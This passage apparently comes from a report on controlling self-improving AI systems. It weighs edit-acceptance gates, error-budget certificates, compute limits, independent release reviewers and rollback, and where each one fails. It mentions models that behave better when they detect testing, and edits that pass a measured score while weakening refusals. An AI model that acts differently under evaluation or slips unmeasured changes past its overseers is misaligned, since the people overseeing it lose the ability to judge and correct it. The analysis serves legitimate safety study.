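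Such a gate also limits the number of updates. If every accepted edit must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point, and the error rate can fall only from 20% to 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 edits. Wang and colleagues also show that a cap on the sum of all step sizes limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Their proof doesn't cover a step-size rule that is sensitive to the training data, and a system tuning its own α might use such a rule.

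Two related proposals limit the chance that a bad edit passes by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) sets a total budget for the chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help. With a budget of 5%, the first edit might get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the tenth about 0.005%, so later edits need much stronger evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar budget, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and subtracts an allowance for how much the edit itself shifts the results. Both certify improvement only on a chosen measure, so an edit that raised a coding score could pass even if it also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

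### What outside controls can enforce

People outside the system can control how many updates it makes and when, but they can't limit a change in behaviour that nobody has measured.

A compute allotment limits the amount of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI using this kind of control in August 2026, when it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. But an allotment is a poor limit on the size of an update. A system that learns to train four times as efficiently gets four times as much training from the same chips, and one that controls its learning rate can make every step larger.

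Release gate staff who are separate from a model's developers can delay or refuse a version, and they have less reason to hurry. But they can judge only what their tests measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. Some models also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so their test results can be misleading.

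Of these controls, only saved versions can reverse a change nobody measured, once somebody notices its effects. The saved copy must include α and the code that sets it. In the example where α keeps rising, if staff restore the weights from update 10 but leave α at 1, any remaining deviation doubles with every update, and the restored model soon fails in the same way. Restoring an old version can't make a password secret again after the faulty version leaked it, or repair a successor that the faulty version helped train.
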